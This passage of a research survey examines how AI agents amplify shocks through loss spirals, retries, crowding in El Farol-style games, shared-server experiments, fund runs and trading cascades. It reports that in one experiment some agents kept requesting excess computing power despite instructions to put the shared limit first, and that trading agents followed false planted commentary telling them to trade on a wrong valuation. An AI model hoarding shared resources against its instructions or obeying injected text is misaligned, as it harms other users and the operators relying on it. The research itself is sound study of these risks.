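If every agent follows the rule, s is 1. With L at 5, if selling everything would lower the price by 10 per cent, g is 0.4 and an initial fall of 1 per cent grows to 1.67 per cent. If selling everything would lower the price by 25 per cent, g is 1. Each fall of 1 per cent then forces sales that cause another fall of 1 per cent, so the multiplier 1/(1 − g) has no finite value.

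In practice even this spiral would end, because agents have less left to sell after each round. If they adjust their holdings continuously, the fraction they still own when the price has fallen from 1 to p is pᴸ⁻¹. After an initial shock of 1 per cent, the final price solves

p = 0.99 − I(1 − p⁴)

With I at 0.25, the price falls by 8.4 per cent in total, and the agents sell about 30 per cent of their holdings. With I at 0.1, the total fall is 1.64 per cent, so the simple formula is nearly right. The formula works well when the loop gain is well below 1. Close to 1, it correctly indicates danger but overestimates the size of the fall.

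An agent knows its own L but probably not I or s, which depend on what other agents own and which rules they follow. Holding assets worth five times its equity may be safe when few others own the same assets and dangerous a year later when many do, even if the agent has changed nothing.

So far, this is only a loss spiral, because L stays constant. A lender that raises margins reduces L and forces even agents that have lost nothing to sell. According to Brunnermeier and Pedersen, one New York bank raised margins for certain borrowers from 20 to 25 per cent in October 1987. A borrower at its limit would then have to reduce L from 5 to 4 by selling a fifth of its assets. If all the agents in the example had to do this, the price would fall by 2 per cent with I at 0.1 and by 5 per cent with I at 0.25, before any further rounds.

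LTCM had prepared for such an increase. It estimated that severe stress could raise margins on top-rated commercial mortgages from 2 to 10 per cent, which would force a fund at its limit to sell four fifths of them. It therefore arranged loans with margins fixed for several weeks. Other firms with similar strategies had no such protection, and their margins rose. LTCM eventually could not fund its positions either. An agent that secures its own limits is still exposed to sales by others that hold the same assets.

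### Where the comparison breaks down

An agent that needs no API calls during an overload usually loses nothing, because API calls are not an inventory that can lose value. An agent waiting for a tool is a partial exception, because it may lose its stored calculations when other agents need the memory, and its next step then takes more computation.

Quotas also refill automatically, unlike a trader's lost capital. Anthropic replenishes a customer's allowance continuously up to the maximum, so with a limit of 500,000 tokens a minute, an agent that has used its whole allowance can send another 50,000-token call after six seconds. A monthly spending cap is more like capital, because money spent on a task that later times out is gone until the next month.

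Tightening one participant's limits can hurt others in financial markets but help them when AI agents share processors. When a financier raises one trader's margin requirement, the trader sells and everyone else's holdings lose value. When a provider cuts one customer's quota, processors become free for other customers. The cut helps only if refusing a call takes the provider much less work than running it and the customer does not resend the call. In Pandey and Singh's tests, the conversations that stayed locked out all retried together every two seconds.

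Quotas also stop some failures from spreading. If one company's agents use up their quota, another company's agents can keep working unless total traffic overloads the service.

Providers can also add processors, but these, like new capital in a market, help only if they arrive soon enough. They can queue requests until there is room, whereas a trader facing a margin call usually has little time to wait for a better price. But queueing helps only if answers arrive before agents give up, as Isaacs and colleagues showed with their long queue.

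In a market, a low price gives outsiders a reason to buy, and their purchases support the price. Computing mostly lacks such a check, because no one who could relieve a slow service gets a comparable reward for doing so, at least where the price of a call stays the same during an overload. Demand falls only if users give up or go elsewhere.

### Self-exciting cascades

Two Federal Reserve researchers have developed a much more general theory of agents that affect one another. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, start with a fleet in which the harm at each agent depends on a shock common to all, a random shock of its own and the average harm at the other agents. Let J be the common shock, ξ the average of the individual shocks and λ the strength of the response to others. If the common shock affects agents equally, the fleet's average harm H satisfies

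H = J + ξ + λH

and therefore H = (J + ξ)/(1 − λ). The multiplier is the one for loop gain, with λ in place of g. At a λ of 0.5, agents that respond to each other suffer twice the harm of agents that don't.

A constant response can only amplify shocks that already exist. In a very large fleet, independent individual shocks average out, so without a common shock the average harm is higher but nearly the same every time. Nagaraj and Lee get a different result when agents respond more strongly under stress, because the change in responsiveness is itself a risk that affects the whole fleet at once. In one example with no other source of common risk, λ is 0.1 in calm conditions and 0.6 in stressed ones, which occur 3 per cent of the time. Average harm is 0.17 in calm conditions and 0.38 under stress, in arbitrary units, and the worst 5 per cent of outcomes average 0.29.

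Nagaraj and Lee conjecture that agents defer more to their peers under stress, and they note that no experiment has tested this. Hard constraints can produce the same pattern without deference. In the example with 120 calls, agents affect one another strongly above the limit and not at all below it.

To follow events over time, they use a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the chance of further events. For a fleet of similar agents, the rate of failures at time t is

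rate(t) = μ + η[φ(t − t₁) + φ(t − t₂) + …]

Here μ is the rate of failures with outside causes, and t₁, t₂ and so on are the times of earlier failures. The function φ describes how the effect of a failure fades, and η is the average number of further failures that one failure directly triggers. Filimonov and Sornette estimated η, the branching ratio, for price changes. If η is below 1, the long-run average rate R satisfies R = μ + ηR, so R = μ/(1 − η). A fleet with two failures an hour from outside causes and an η of 0.8 averages ten failures an hour in total. If η is above 1, the number of failures grows without limit.

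For fleets in which agents affect each other unequally, Nagaraj and Lee use a matrix of the average number of failures that each agent triggers in each other agent. The fleet is stable if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures how much a cascade grows per generation, is below 1. Their simulations matched the predicted rates to within 1 per cent, except close to the threshold. At an η of 0.95, the results varied so much that Nagaraj and Lee left them out of the comparison. The loop gain of a real system is likely to be similarly hard to measure near the threshold, where the answer matters most.

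The simple Hawkes process leaves out two features of the compute example. Events can only make other events more likely, so the model cannot represent agents that stop making calls after a failure and free capacity for others. It also has only one normal level of activity. If η is below 1, the fleet always returns to that level after a shock, whereas the service with 120 calls can remain stuck. The model could reproduce a metastable failure only if η rose with the number of recent failures.

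Nagaraj and Lee prove that splitting a uniform fleet into m isolated groups divides the branching ratio by m, so a fleet with a ratio of 1.5 becomes stable when split in two. The proof assumes that the split removes the effects between groups and leaves those within each group unchanged. This assumption can fail when agents share capacity. If an operator divides the 100 agents and 120 calls into two groups, each with 50 agents and 60 calls, each group has the same ratio of demand to capacity as before and can get stuck in the same way. The split stops a fault in one group from reaching the other, but it does not reduce the loop gain within either.

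Nagaraj and Lee also argue that nothing can absorb harm from AI agents the way capital absorbs a bank's losses. Capital works because it and the loss are both sums of money, and later income can replace what was lost. No reserve can undo an agent's irreversible action, so the analogy between capital and quotas is limited. Spare tokens can cover repeating a task that timed out, because the loss and the reserve are both amounts of computing, but they cannot restore a deleted database.

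The theory does not estimate how close real fleets are to the threshold. Nagaraj and Lee describe all their parameters as illustrative and calibrate none to a real deployment or market. They also warn that data on a whole fleet may not reveal the cause of simultaneous failures, because a hidden common shock, failures that trigger one another and agents that respond to their peers can all produce the same totals. Telling these causes apart requires deliberately varying how agents interact. For example, an operator with several independent groups of servers could change the retry rule in some groups and compare how each group recovers from similar faults.

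## Why similar AI agents crowd the same resource

Agents can crowd a resource just by drawing the same conclusion from the same information, even without retries or borrowed money. Crowding is easier to study than most cascades because researchers can put a small group of agents in a simulation and vary what each one sees.

### The El Farol problem

The economist W. Brian Arthur published the standard model of crowding in 1994. It is named after El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe, New Mexico. Suppose 100 people want to go to the bar, but they enjoy it only if no more than 60 show up, and they all have to decide at the same time without consulting each other. If everyone predicts attendance by the same method, the prediction will be wrong, because all 100 go when it is 60 or fewer and nobody goes when it is more.

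The minority game is a simpler version of the El Farol bar game, in which an odd number of players choose between two options and those on the less popular side win. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) reports that if all players use the same strategy to predict the outcome, the group either falls into a regular cycle or leaves capacity unused. Both outcomes have occurred in groups of AI agents.

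People could avoid the problem by choosing at random. If each of the 100 goes with a probability of 60 per cent, independently of the others, attendance will usually be between 50 and 70. But this works only if their choices really are independent. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, give the variance of attendance when they are not:

variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

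Here N is the number of agents, p is the probability that each one goes, and ρ is the correlation between the choices of any two agents. With 100 people and p = 0.6, average attendance is 60 whatever the correlation, so the average can't be used to judge the risk of overcrowding. The standard deviation is 4.9 people with no correlation. A correlation of only 0.1 raises it to 16, so a crowd of 80 is no longer unusual. If ρ is 1, either everyone comes or nobody does.

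### Sixteen agents and two servers

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave 16 agents one job each to run on one of two shared, simulated servers. Server A could run six jobs a round and server B two. In each of four rounds, an agent could send its job to A, send it to B or wait. When a server received too many jobs, a lottery decided which ones it ran, and the other agents had to try again. The agents could not communicate, and each had instructions to finish its own job before the deadline.

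In one test, neither server failed, and the agents could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round. All 12 groups of 16 agents, running OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, behaved identically. First, every agent chose A, which ran six jobs. The ten rejected agents then all switched to B, which had been idle and could run only two. The remaining eight all went back to A. The servers had enough capacity to finish the 16 jobs in two rounds, but the groups took four. When the researchers hid the request counts, most of the rejected agents tried A again, and the jobs finished sooner.

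The same counts helped when conditions changed. In the main experiment, A was down for the first two rounds, and a status report two rounds out of date still listed it as down after it recovered. A successful request in the previous round was then the only sign that A was working again. In one version of this test, agents running Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 74 per cent of their deadlines without the counts and 20 per cent with them.

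The agents rarely discovered the recovery on their own. The researchers scripted the first two rounds so that no agent had yet tried A, the recovered server, then let Luna and Haiku agents choose freely. Without instructions explaining that the server might recover, none of 1,152 decisions went to A. With that explanation and a more detailed status report, 99 per cent of Haiku agents chose A, leaving B unused in 11 of 12 groups.

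To study what happens after a discovery, Ezaki and colleagues scripted the first three rounds so that nine agents remained with one round left. They then showed all nine a record of a successful request at A. The two servers could finish eight of the nine jobs, for example if seven agents chose A and two chose B. They ran the test on 24 groups for each of five models. With Luna, Haiku, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, nearly every agent chose A, and the groups finished six jobs or barely more. Agents running Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite sent about two thirds of their requests to B, the smaller server, and finished 4.88 jobs on average.

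An agent that joined eight others at A had a two-in-three chance of finishing its job, but it would have been certain to finish at B. Because all nine had the same information, they had no basis for deciding which of them should go to B. They would have done better to choose at random. If each had picked A with a probability of about 74 per cent, the groups would have finished 7.40 jobs on average.

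Telling agents how many others were competing did not solve the crowding problem. When told that nine were still active, Haiku agents continued to choose A every time. Luna agents given the same information moved towards A with one layout of the status report and away from it with another.

The layout also mattered more generally. With a compact report, 74 per cent of Luna agents chose A after seeing the successful request, almost exactly the best rate for random choice, and they finished 7.33 jobs. With a longer report that gave the same capacities, 98 per cent chose A and they finished 6.17. *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), from the same group, describes a similar effect in agents that moved around a circle after reading a description of the others' positions. Groups of GPT agents synchronized when the description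 used numerical summaries and never did when it used histograms. Claude agents did the opposite when the agents' influence on each other was strong. So an operator can't tell from the choice of model alone whether its agents will crowd.

### Giving each agent a different number

Agents with identical information can divide themselves between two servers reliably only if something makes them different. Ezaki and colleagues added a random number between 0 and 1 to each agent's prompt, without saying what it was for. In some groups all nine agents received the same number, while in others each received a different one. The researchers used the same 24 numbers equally often in both arrangements, so only the grouping changed. The table gives the average number of jobs finished, out of eight.

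| Model | No number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Sol seems to have used the number as a threshold. In a separate test, none of the 150 Sol agents with a number below 0.7 chose B, whereas 44 of the 66 with a higher number did. This rule divided the nine agents in a group sensibly when they all had different numbers, but when they shared one, they tended to make the same choice. In 17 of the 24 groups with a shared number, every agent chose A. The other seven groups sent most of their requests to B and finished only two to four jobs.

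Sol agents chose A 160 times out of 216 when they shared a number and 158 times when they did not. An operator who looked only at the average split between the servers would have seen almost no difference between the best and worst arrangements.

Agents can also find a shared number that nobody meant them to use. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), each agent in a group of four had to decide separately whether to take part in a task, and the target was for a third of them to do so. Each prompt contained an identifier, a long string of digits and letters irrelevant to the decision. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to read it as a number and take part if it fell in the lowest third of the possible range.

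This worked well when every agent had its own random identifier. When all four agents shared one identifier, the average participation rate stayed about right, but 91 per cent of the Sol groups and 88 per cent of the Gemini groups were unanimous. If the agents had chosen independently, only about a fifth of the groups would have been unanimous. Telling the agents to choose at random and independently of each other reduced unanimity to 61 per cent for Sol and 69 per cent for Gemini, which is still far too high.

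Agents can crowd a resource even when their identifiers differ. One common type of identifier begins with the time it was created, so identifiers created in the same millisecond start with the same digits. When the agents received identifiers of this type, more than 90 per cent of them took part instead of a third. Each agent's private number therefore has to be random as well as unique.

Some models also need to be told what to do with the number. Haiku agents ignored it in the server test, and Opus refused to answer a third of the prompts that contained one. When the instructions sent every agent with a number below 0.22 to B and all the others to A, Sol and Haiku agents followed them exactly and finished an average of 7.46 jobs. (The threshold is about two ninths because B could run two of the nine jobs.) Luna agents did worse with a vaguer rule that sent those with low numbers to B and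 let the others choose. Many of the others also chose B, and the average fell from 6.25 jobs to 5.25.

Even a perfect random rule would finish fewer than eight jobs on average, because the number of agents it sends to each server varies by chance. The agents would need assigned places to finish eight every time. Ezaki and colleagues suggest a coordinator that sees all the waiting jobs and allocates them one by one, but they have not tested it.

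### When crowding wastes work

Crowding does no harm if the chosen server can finish all the work before the deadline. Suppose that n jobs are waiting, that h rounds remain, and that the two servers can run a and b jobs a round. If every agent chooses A, the number of jobs that miss the deadline unnecessarily is

min(n, h(a + b)) − min(n, ha)

where min means the smaller of the two amounts. The first part is what both servers could finish together and the second is what A can finish alone. With nine jobs, one round, and capacities of six and two, the loss is 8 − 6 = 2. If only six jobs are waiting, it is 6 − 6 = 0. With a second round, it is 9 − 9 = 0.

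Ezaki and colleagues tested these cases. Haiku agents always chose A and lost exactly the number of jobs that the formula predicts. In a harder case, A could run only three jobs, so the two servers could finish five between them. The record of a successful request then raised the share of Luna agents that chose A from 36 to 91 per cent and reduced the number of finished jobs from 4.71 to 3.75.

The deadline also explains why the groups that swung between the servers lost no jobs. It gave them enough time to make up for crowding the same server, though they needed all four rounds. With a deadline one round earlier, two of the 16 jobs would have failed, even though the servers could have run 24 jobs in three rounds.

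### Seven small models and a scarce resource

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, examined whether more sophisticated agents share a limited resource better. Seven agents repeatedly decided whether to use a resource that could serve between one and six of them. If too many used it, the resource was overloaded and the agents that stayed away won the round. Otherwise, the agents that used it won.

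The agents ran very small language models that might fit in a car or a medical device, and had no access to the capacity. Each model predicted how many agents would come next based on attendance in recent rounds. A program outside the agent, which had access to the capacity, turned this forecast into a probability of going. Some agents tended to follow the forecast and others to do the opposite. Johnson compared five levels of sophistication.

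| Level | How the agents decide |
|---|---|
| 1 | At random, with a probability equal to capacity divided by the number of agents |
| 2 | Identical models, and each agent learns how far to follow its forecast |
| 3 | Different models, without learning |
| 4 | Different models, with learning |
| 5 | Different models, with learning, and agents form groups with others like them |

When the resource could serve three agents or fewer, level 1 caused the fewest overloads and level 2 the most. When it could serve four or more, levels 4 and 5 did best, and at the highest capacities they almost never overloaded it. The ranking reversed where capacity was about half the number of agents. Johnson found the reversal at a similar point with 11 and 15 agents, and recommends that designers calculate the ratio of capacity to agents before deciding how sophisticated to make their agents.

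The comparison favors level 1 because its random rule already has the probability that makes average demand equal to capacity. At the other levels, capacity affects an agent's decision only through its model's forecast, and nothing ensures that average demand will equal capacity. Level 1 therefore shows how well random choice can work when someone has set the probability correctly, but not that simple agents would find that probability on their own.

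A rough calculation suggests that this advantage explains much of the reversal. The table shows how often the more sophisticated agents would overload the resource if, at every capacity, they did no better than seven people who each toss a fair coin.

| Capacity | Random rule set to capacity | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
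| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The ranking changes between capacities of three and four, as it does in Johnson's results. At a capacity of one, the coin toss causes an overload in 94 per cent of rounds, compared with the 91.5 per cent Johnson measured at level 5. Johnson notes that when capacity was plentiful, only about three or four of the level 5 agents came. They left much of the resource unused, which is partly why they rarely overloaded it.

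Correlation between the agents also mattered. At level 5, they usually split into two opposing groups of three, with one agent on its own. To estimate how much attendance can swing, Johnson adds the squares of the group sizes, which gives 3² + 3² + 1² = 19. If all seven moved together, as identical agents that learn sometimes did, the figure would be 7² = 49. With 15 agents, forming groups reduced overloads by 11.9 percentage points when capacity was 40 per cent of the number of agents, but increased them by 8.9 points when it was 67 per cent. Johnson programmed the mechanism by which the agents formed groups, so they did not invent this behaviour themselves.

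Individual agents can score well even when the system fails. At a capacity of one, the level 5 agents that followed their forecasts won 84 per cent of the time, although the resource was overloaded in more than 90 per cent of rounds. They could win by staying away while others overloaded the resource, so their rewards gave them no incentive to change.

### Larger models

Mori and Johnson ran 43 similar tests with commercial models. The groups had only three or four agents, but each agent knew the capacity and the group size. With four agents and two places, the larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) caused an overload in 72.5 per cent of rounds. Smaller models from the same companies did so in 53.8 per cent. Agents that chose by tossing a coin would have done so in 31.25 per cent.

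This is only weak evidence that larger models are worse. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the tests also differed in the personalities the prompts gave the agents and in how much randomness the researchers added to their decisions. Personality alone had a large effect. With three agents and one place, groups of cautious agents caused an overload in 25 per cent of rounds and groups of optimists in 89 per cent, although all of them ran the larger models. If each agent had instead tried for the place at random with a probability of one in three, the expected rate would be 26 per cent.

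The agents were also trying to win rather than to avoid an overload. With three agents and one place, the average number of winners in a round is 3p(1 − p), where p is the probability that each agent comes. This average is highest when p is one half, at which point half of all rounds end in an overload. A group could therefore win often and still overload the resource much more often than the random rule does. With four agents and two places, however, a probability of one half both produces the most winners and matches average demand to capacity, so the agents' aim cannot explain the poor results of that test.

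Letting agents talk to each other may reduce overloads. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025), 20 agents could communicate and form social groups. According to Mori and Johnson's summary, attendance hovered slightly above capacity, so the agents did not completely solve the problem. The experiment was not designed to measure overload.

A more capable model can also lose its advantage as more agents use it. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, had 11 agents play the minority game, some with Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest with the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Their theory assumes that weaker agents lean slightly towards one side and that stronger agents notice this and choose the other. A weaker agent picks the favoured side with probability ½ + ε, and a stronger agent picks the opposite side with probability q. In a large population,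 the stronger agents stop winning once their share of the population reaches

f* = 2ε / (2ε + 2q − 1)

If ε is 0.1 and q is 0.8, f* is 0.2/0.8, or a quarter. If the stronger agents make up a larger share than this, they cause the crowding they were trying to avoid. In this formula, a higher q lowers f*, so a more reliable model reaches this point at a smaller share.

In the experiment, a single Pro agent had a small and uncertain advantage, which disappeared when Pro's share of the agents reached about 13 per cent. When six of the 11 agents ran Pro, they did worse than the Flash-Lite agents. Chong and colleagues then gave each agent a private random number. This made the Pro agents' choices less alike at two of the three shares tested, but it did not restore their advantage. Few of the recorded choices followed the number. Results from 11 agents and one pair of models are tentative, but they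 match one finding from the server experiments: only some models use a private number without being told to.

### Five agents that ask for too much

In the server and bar experiments, agents would gain by spreading out if they knew how. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), each agent could instead always gain by taking more. Five agents, which produced images, text, video, code and speech, shared a server that could supply 20 units of computing power. In each of five rounds, every agent requested between two and eight units, and its work improved with the amount it received. If the requests totaled more than 20 units, the server multiplied each request by (20/X)², where X was the total.

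The square makes overload wasteful. If all five agents ask for four units, each receives four. If all of them ask for eight, the total is 40 and each receives 8 × (20/40)² = 2, so the server delivers only ten units, half its capacity. But an agent that asks for eight while the others ask for four receives 8 × (20/24)² = 5.6 units, and the others receive only 2.8 each. Under this rule, a larger request always brings an agent more computing power.

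Huang and colleagues tried to change this behaviour by telling some agents to put their own work first, telling some to put the shared limit first, and giving others both goals without a ranking. The server lost less capacity when the shared limit came first or when the goals had no ranking, but none of the instructions ended the overload. Although the agents received a report every round of how much the server had reduced their shares, some kept their requests high and left it to the others to cut back.

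The researchers conclude that such systems may need better coordination or hard constraints. For instance, a cap of four units per agent would keep the total within 20 however much the agents requested, although an agent with little to do would leave part of its share unused. Private random numbers would not help, because these agents had an incentive to request too much even if they knew exactly what the others would do.

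### Different models or different actions

Johnson concludes that mixing different models increases overload when capacity is scarce, but in the server experiment, giving agents different inputs reduced waste. The two results seem to conflict, because both changes should make agents less alike.

Most of the conflict comes from the choice of baseline. In Johnson's study, mixed models did worse than the level 1 agents, which chose independently and at the right rate. A fairer comparison is between mixed and identical models that both learn. In that comparison, the identical models did worse when capacity was scarce.

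Different models can also act alike. In the identifier tests, Ezaki and colleagues found that GPT-6 Sol and two Gemini models reached the same decision about the same identifier 91 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with the 53 per cent expected if they chose independently. They did not test groups that mixed these models, but a company that bought from both OpenAI and Google to spread its risk might gain little if all its agents read the same identifier. Agents that run the same model can also act differently, as when the nine Sol agents in a group divided themselves well between the servers as soon as their numbers differed.

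Crowding depends on whether the agents' actions are correlated, so using several models helps only to the extent that it reduces that correlation. Average demand matters too, because independent agents will still overload a resource if each of them asks for it too often. Mori and Johnson's optimists overloaded the resource in 89 per cent of rounds, even though their actions were only weakly correlated, because nearly all of them asked for it nearly every time.

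### Overload without collapse

All these experiments show overload or wasted capacity, but none shows a collapse that sustains itself. Most could not have produced one, because an overload did not create extra demand. In the two-server simulation, rejected jobs used no server capacity, and no queue of late work built up. Finished jobs also left the system, so the load fell from round to round. In the bar games, an agent that missed its turn did not need two places in the next round. Overload could continue for hundreds of rounds, but only because agents kept asking too often or at the same time. In a market, by contrast, an agent that has to sell leaves the others with less capital for the next round.

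The feedback in these games mostly runs in the other direction, because agents respond to a crowded round by staying away or going elsewhere. This makes the loop gain negative, which usually stabilizes a system, but agents can overreact. Suppose one of two equal servers has 10 more agents than the other. If 5 agents switch, the load is even. If 12 switch, the other server has 14 more. If the agents keep overreacting in the same proportion, the difference grows to about 20 and then 27, until everyone is on one side. The loop gain here is −1.4, and the swings grow because it is below −1.

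The ten rejected Luna agents overreacted in this way when they all moved to a server with two places. Their swing ended when the jobs ran out. It might have continued if new jobs had arrived in every round, but Ezaki and colleagues did not test that.

The result closest to a lasting failure comes from another of the group's experiments, *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026). Agents chose between roads after receiving advice. When they received only the advice, traffic stayed near the point where no agent could gain by switching roads. When every agent was also warned that others might follow the same advice, their choices stopped changing and the congestion persisted. However, the shared warning sustained the congestion, and the load did not grow with each failure.

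Huang and colleagues' server comes closer to a cascade in one respect, because a larger request from one agent directly reduced what the others received. But no agent could request more than eight units, and unfinished work did not carry over, so the damage had a fixed limit. To test for a self-sustaining collapse, researchers would have to let unfinished work accumulate as new work arrived, cause a brief overload, and check whether the overload continued after its cause was gone. Zhang and Wang did this on real model servers, but their clients followed fixed retry rules and could not choose to wait or go elsewhere.

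## AI agents in financial markets

Crowding on a server makes some agents miss a turn, but crowding in a market can set off sales that trigger more sales. Researchers have used simulated funds and markets to test whether AI agents withdraw or sell without good reason, and whether one agent's sale makes the next one more likely.

### A run on a mutual fund

A mutual fund pools investors' money, and investors can usually redeem their shares for cash. To pay them, the fund may have to sell assets at low prices, and the investors who stay bear the loss. Anyone who expects others to redeem therefore has a reason to redeem first, even if the fund's investments are sound.

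Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, replaced the investors in a standard model of such runs with AI agents. The fund has 50 investors, of whom 30 can redeem and 20 always stay. An investor who redeems receives $1, but the fund has to sell assets worth $1.25 to raise it. An investor who stays receives

2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

where W is the number who redeem and θ measures the strength of the fund's investments on a scale from 0 to 1.

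Suppose θ is 0.6. Staying pays $1.20 if nobody redeems, exactly $1 if 20 others do, and 79 cents if all 29 others do. The best choice therefore depends on what the others choose. Redeeming is best whatever they do if θ is below 0.5, and staying is best whatever they do if θ is above about 0.77. Between those values, two outcomes are possible in theory. Either everyone stays or everyone redeems, and everyone is better off if they all stay.

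The researchers compared Q-learning agents with separate copies of the language model DeepSeek R1, both acting as investors. The Q-learning agents learned by trial and error over 500,000 rounds. They kept a running estimate of what each choice earned at each level of θ, usually made the choice with the higher estimate, and occasionally experimented. The copies of DeepSeek R1 read the rules and decided once, without practice.

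In one version of the game, the fund paid a return of 2 with probability θ and otherwise defaulted, paying nothing. The average return was the same as before, so investors who care only about averages should not change their behaviour. In another version, each investor received only a private and slightly inaccurate estimate of θ. Theory then predicts a single outcome, in which investors redeem if their estimate is below a threshold. The paper's formula gives a threshold of about 0.57 for these numbers.

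| Version | Theory | Q-learning agents | DeepSeek R1 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known θ, no default | All redeem below 0.5 and none above 0.77, with either outcome possible in between | All redeem below 0.56 and none above | As predicted at the extremes, but only some redeem in between |
| Known θ, possible default | The same | Most redeem until θ is about 0.85 | Almost unchanged |
| Private estimates with larger errors | Redemptions fall from all to none around 0.57 | More redeem than predicted | Close to the prediction |

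### Why the learning agents ran

The Q-learning agents ran because they gave too much weight to bad luck. After each round, an agent's new estimate is 90 per cent of the old one plus 10 per cent of the latest payoff. At a θ of 0.8, staying earns an average of $1.60 if everyone stays. A default pays nothing, which cuts the estimate by a tenth. Five defaults in a row reduce it from $1.60 to 94 cents, less than the certain $1 from redeeming. The agent then redeems, and it can discover its mistake only by experimenting, which it does less often as training goes on. Anand and colleagues call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which avoids even cold stoves after sitting on a hot one.

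The mistake is easier to make when other agents redeem. If all 29 others redeem, an agent that stays when θ is 0.8 earns an average of only $1.05, and a single default lowers an accurate estimate to below $1.

However, an earlier draft of *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2025) tests a single Q-learning investor. That investor also redeemed far too often when the fund could default, and behaved much like the group. Most of the group's excess redemptions therefore came from an error that each agent would have made alone, and feedback between agents added some more. To an outside observer, the result would still look like a run.

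The size of the error depends on the set-up. When a defaulting fund still paid back 75 cents, the agents stopped redeeming at a θ about 0.2 lower, and no longer redeemed where staying was clearly best. When every investor could redeem and the fund could run out of cash, most redeemed at values of θ up to about 0.95. The error also occurs only if the agents gradually stop experimenting. Anand and colleagues justify this assumption by the cost of training, but a trading firm that kept testing its algorithm could correct some of the error.

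### Why the language models disagreed

The DeepSeek agents did the calculations well. The researchers extracted from their reasoning the number of redemptions at which staying stops paying, and it matched the formula almost exactly. But when θ was in the middle range, identical agents with identical instructions formed different expectations. Some expected everyone to stay, some assumed that each investor was equally likely to stay or leave, and some prepared for the worst. The instructions gave them no reason to prefer one assumption, so tiny numerical differences between runs of the model could change the answer.

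Private estimates of θ removed this disagreement. Every agent then assumed that each of the others would redeem if its estimate was below some threshold, and the group's behaviour became predictable. Private information helped these agents agree on how the others would choose, whereas private random numbers in Ezaki and colleagues' server experiments helped some agents make different choices.

Fewer agents redeemed when the instructions described the same game without mentioning funds or money. Anand and colleagues suspect that training makes language models more cautious about financial risk, but they did not test this. The choice of model may also matter. The earlier draft used OpenAI's o3-mini, whose agents switched at nearly the same θ, about 0.51, when selling assets cost the fund only 5 per cent extra. When it cost 35 per cent extra, they switched at about 0.60, though some still redeemed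 at values up to 0.85.

The study compares AI agents with a theory, not with people, so it cannot show that AI investors run more often than human ones. In the main tests of language models, each agent also decided only once and never saw anyone else leave, so the tests omit an important part of a real run.

### Traders with the same information

In a market, agents can also go wrong together because they read the same news. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, divide a trader's behaviour into two parts. One part responds to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, and the other is everything else, such as reactions to trends or commentary. If the second part has variance σ² for each trader and a correlation of ρ between any two traders, the variance of the average across N traders is

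(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as more traders join, but the second does not. Correlation made attendance at the El Farol bar swing for the same reason.

Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 market scenarios. The variance was 0.021 for a single model, and averaging more models could not bring it below 0.010. Pairs of more capable models behaved more alike, but whether a pair came from the same company made no significant difference. The evidence is limited because seven models make only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them. Still, it suggests that a market may gain little diversity if its traders buy their models from different companies.

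They then replaced random traders in a simulated market with agents running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a small Gemini model. The agents received a roughly accurate estimate of the asset's value, and the more of them there were, the closer the price stayed to the true value. The result reversed when every agent also read eight comments a round claiming that the estimate was 25 to 30 per cent too high. In a market with only AI agents, the average price error was then five to seven times as large as with random traders. Every order moved the price towards the true value under ordinary mixed commentary, but only 42 per cent of Sonnet's orders did so under the false commentary.

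The false comments also told the agents to trade on the lower figure, so the experiment partly measures how readily they follow instructions in what they read. It also tests a common shock, since falling prices did not make the comments more negative and no agent's sale forced another to sell.

### Sales that lead to more sales

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) tested feedback more directly. Wang and Saxena first recorded how three models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, managed a holding of 300 shares. After an unsourced headline that the company was under investigation, Luna sold in 77 per cent of cases and the other two sold every time. When the models sold, they nearly always sold the whole holding.

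The models reacted differently when only the price changed. Luna did not trade. DeepSeek sold in 89 per cent of cases when the price had dropped 6 per cent in five minutes and its holding was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall if it had just acquired its shares, but sometimes sold if it was losing money.

Wang and Saxena then put hundreds of agents that behaved in these ways into a simulated market for one stock, worth $100. Each agent made a decision every four minutes. Other traders bought 80 shares a second for each dollar the price was below $100. An outside seller sold 220,000 shares in five minutes, or about 733 a second. The other traders would buy shares that fast only at about $9.20 below $100, and without agents the price did fall by 9.2 per cent. With DeepSeek agents in the market, it fell much further.

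| DeepSeek agents | Deepest fall | Implied loop gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2% | 0 |
| 200 | 13.8% | 0.33 |
| 400 | 17.3% | 0.47 |
| 800 | 23.7% | 0.61 |

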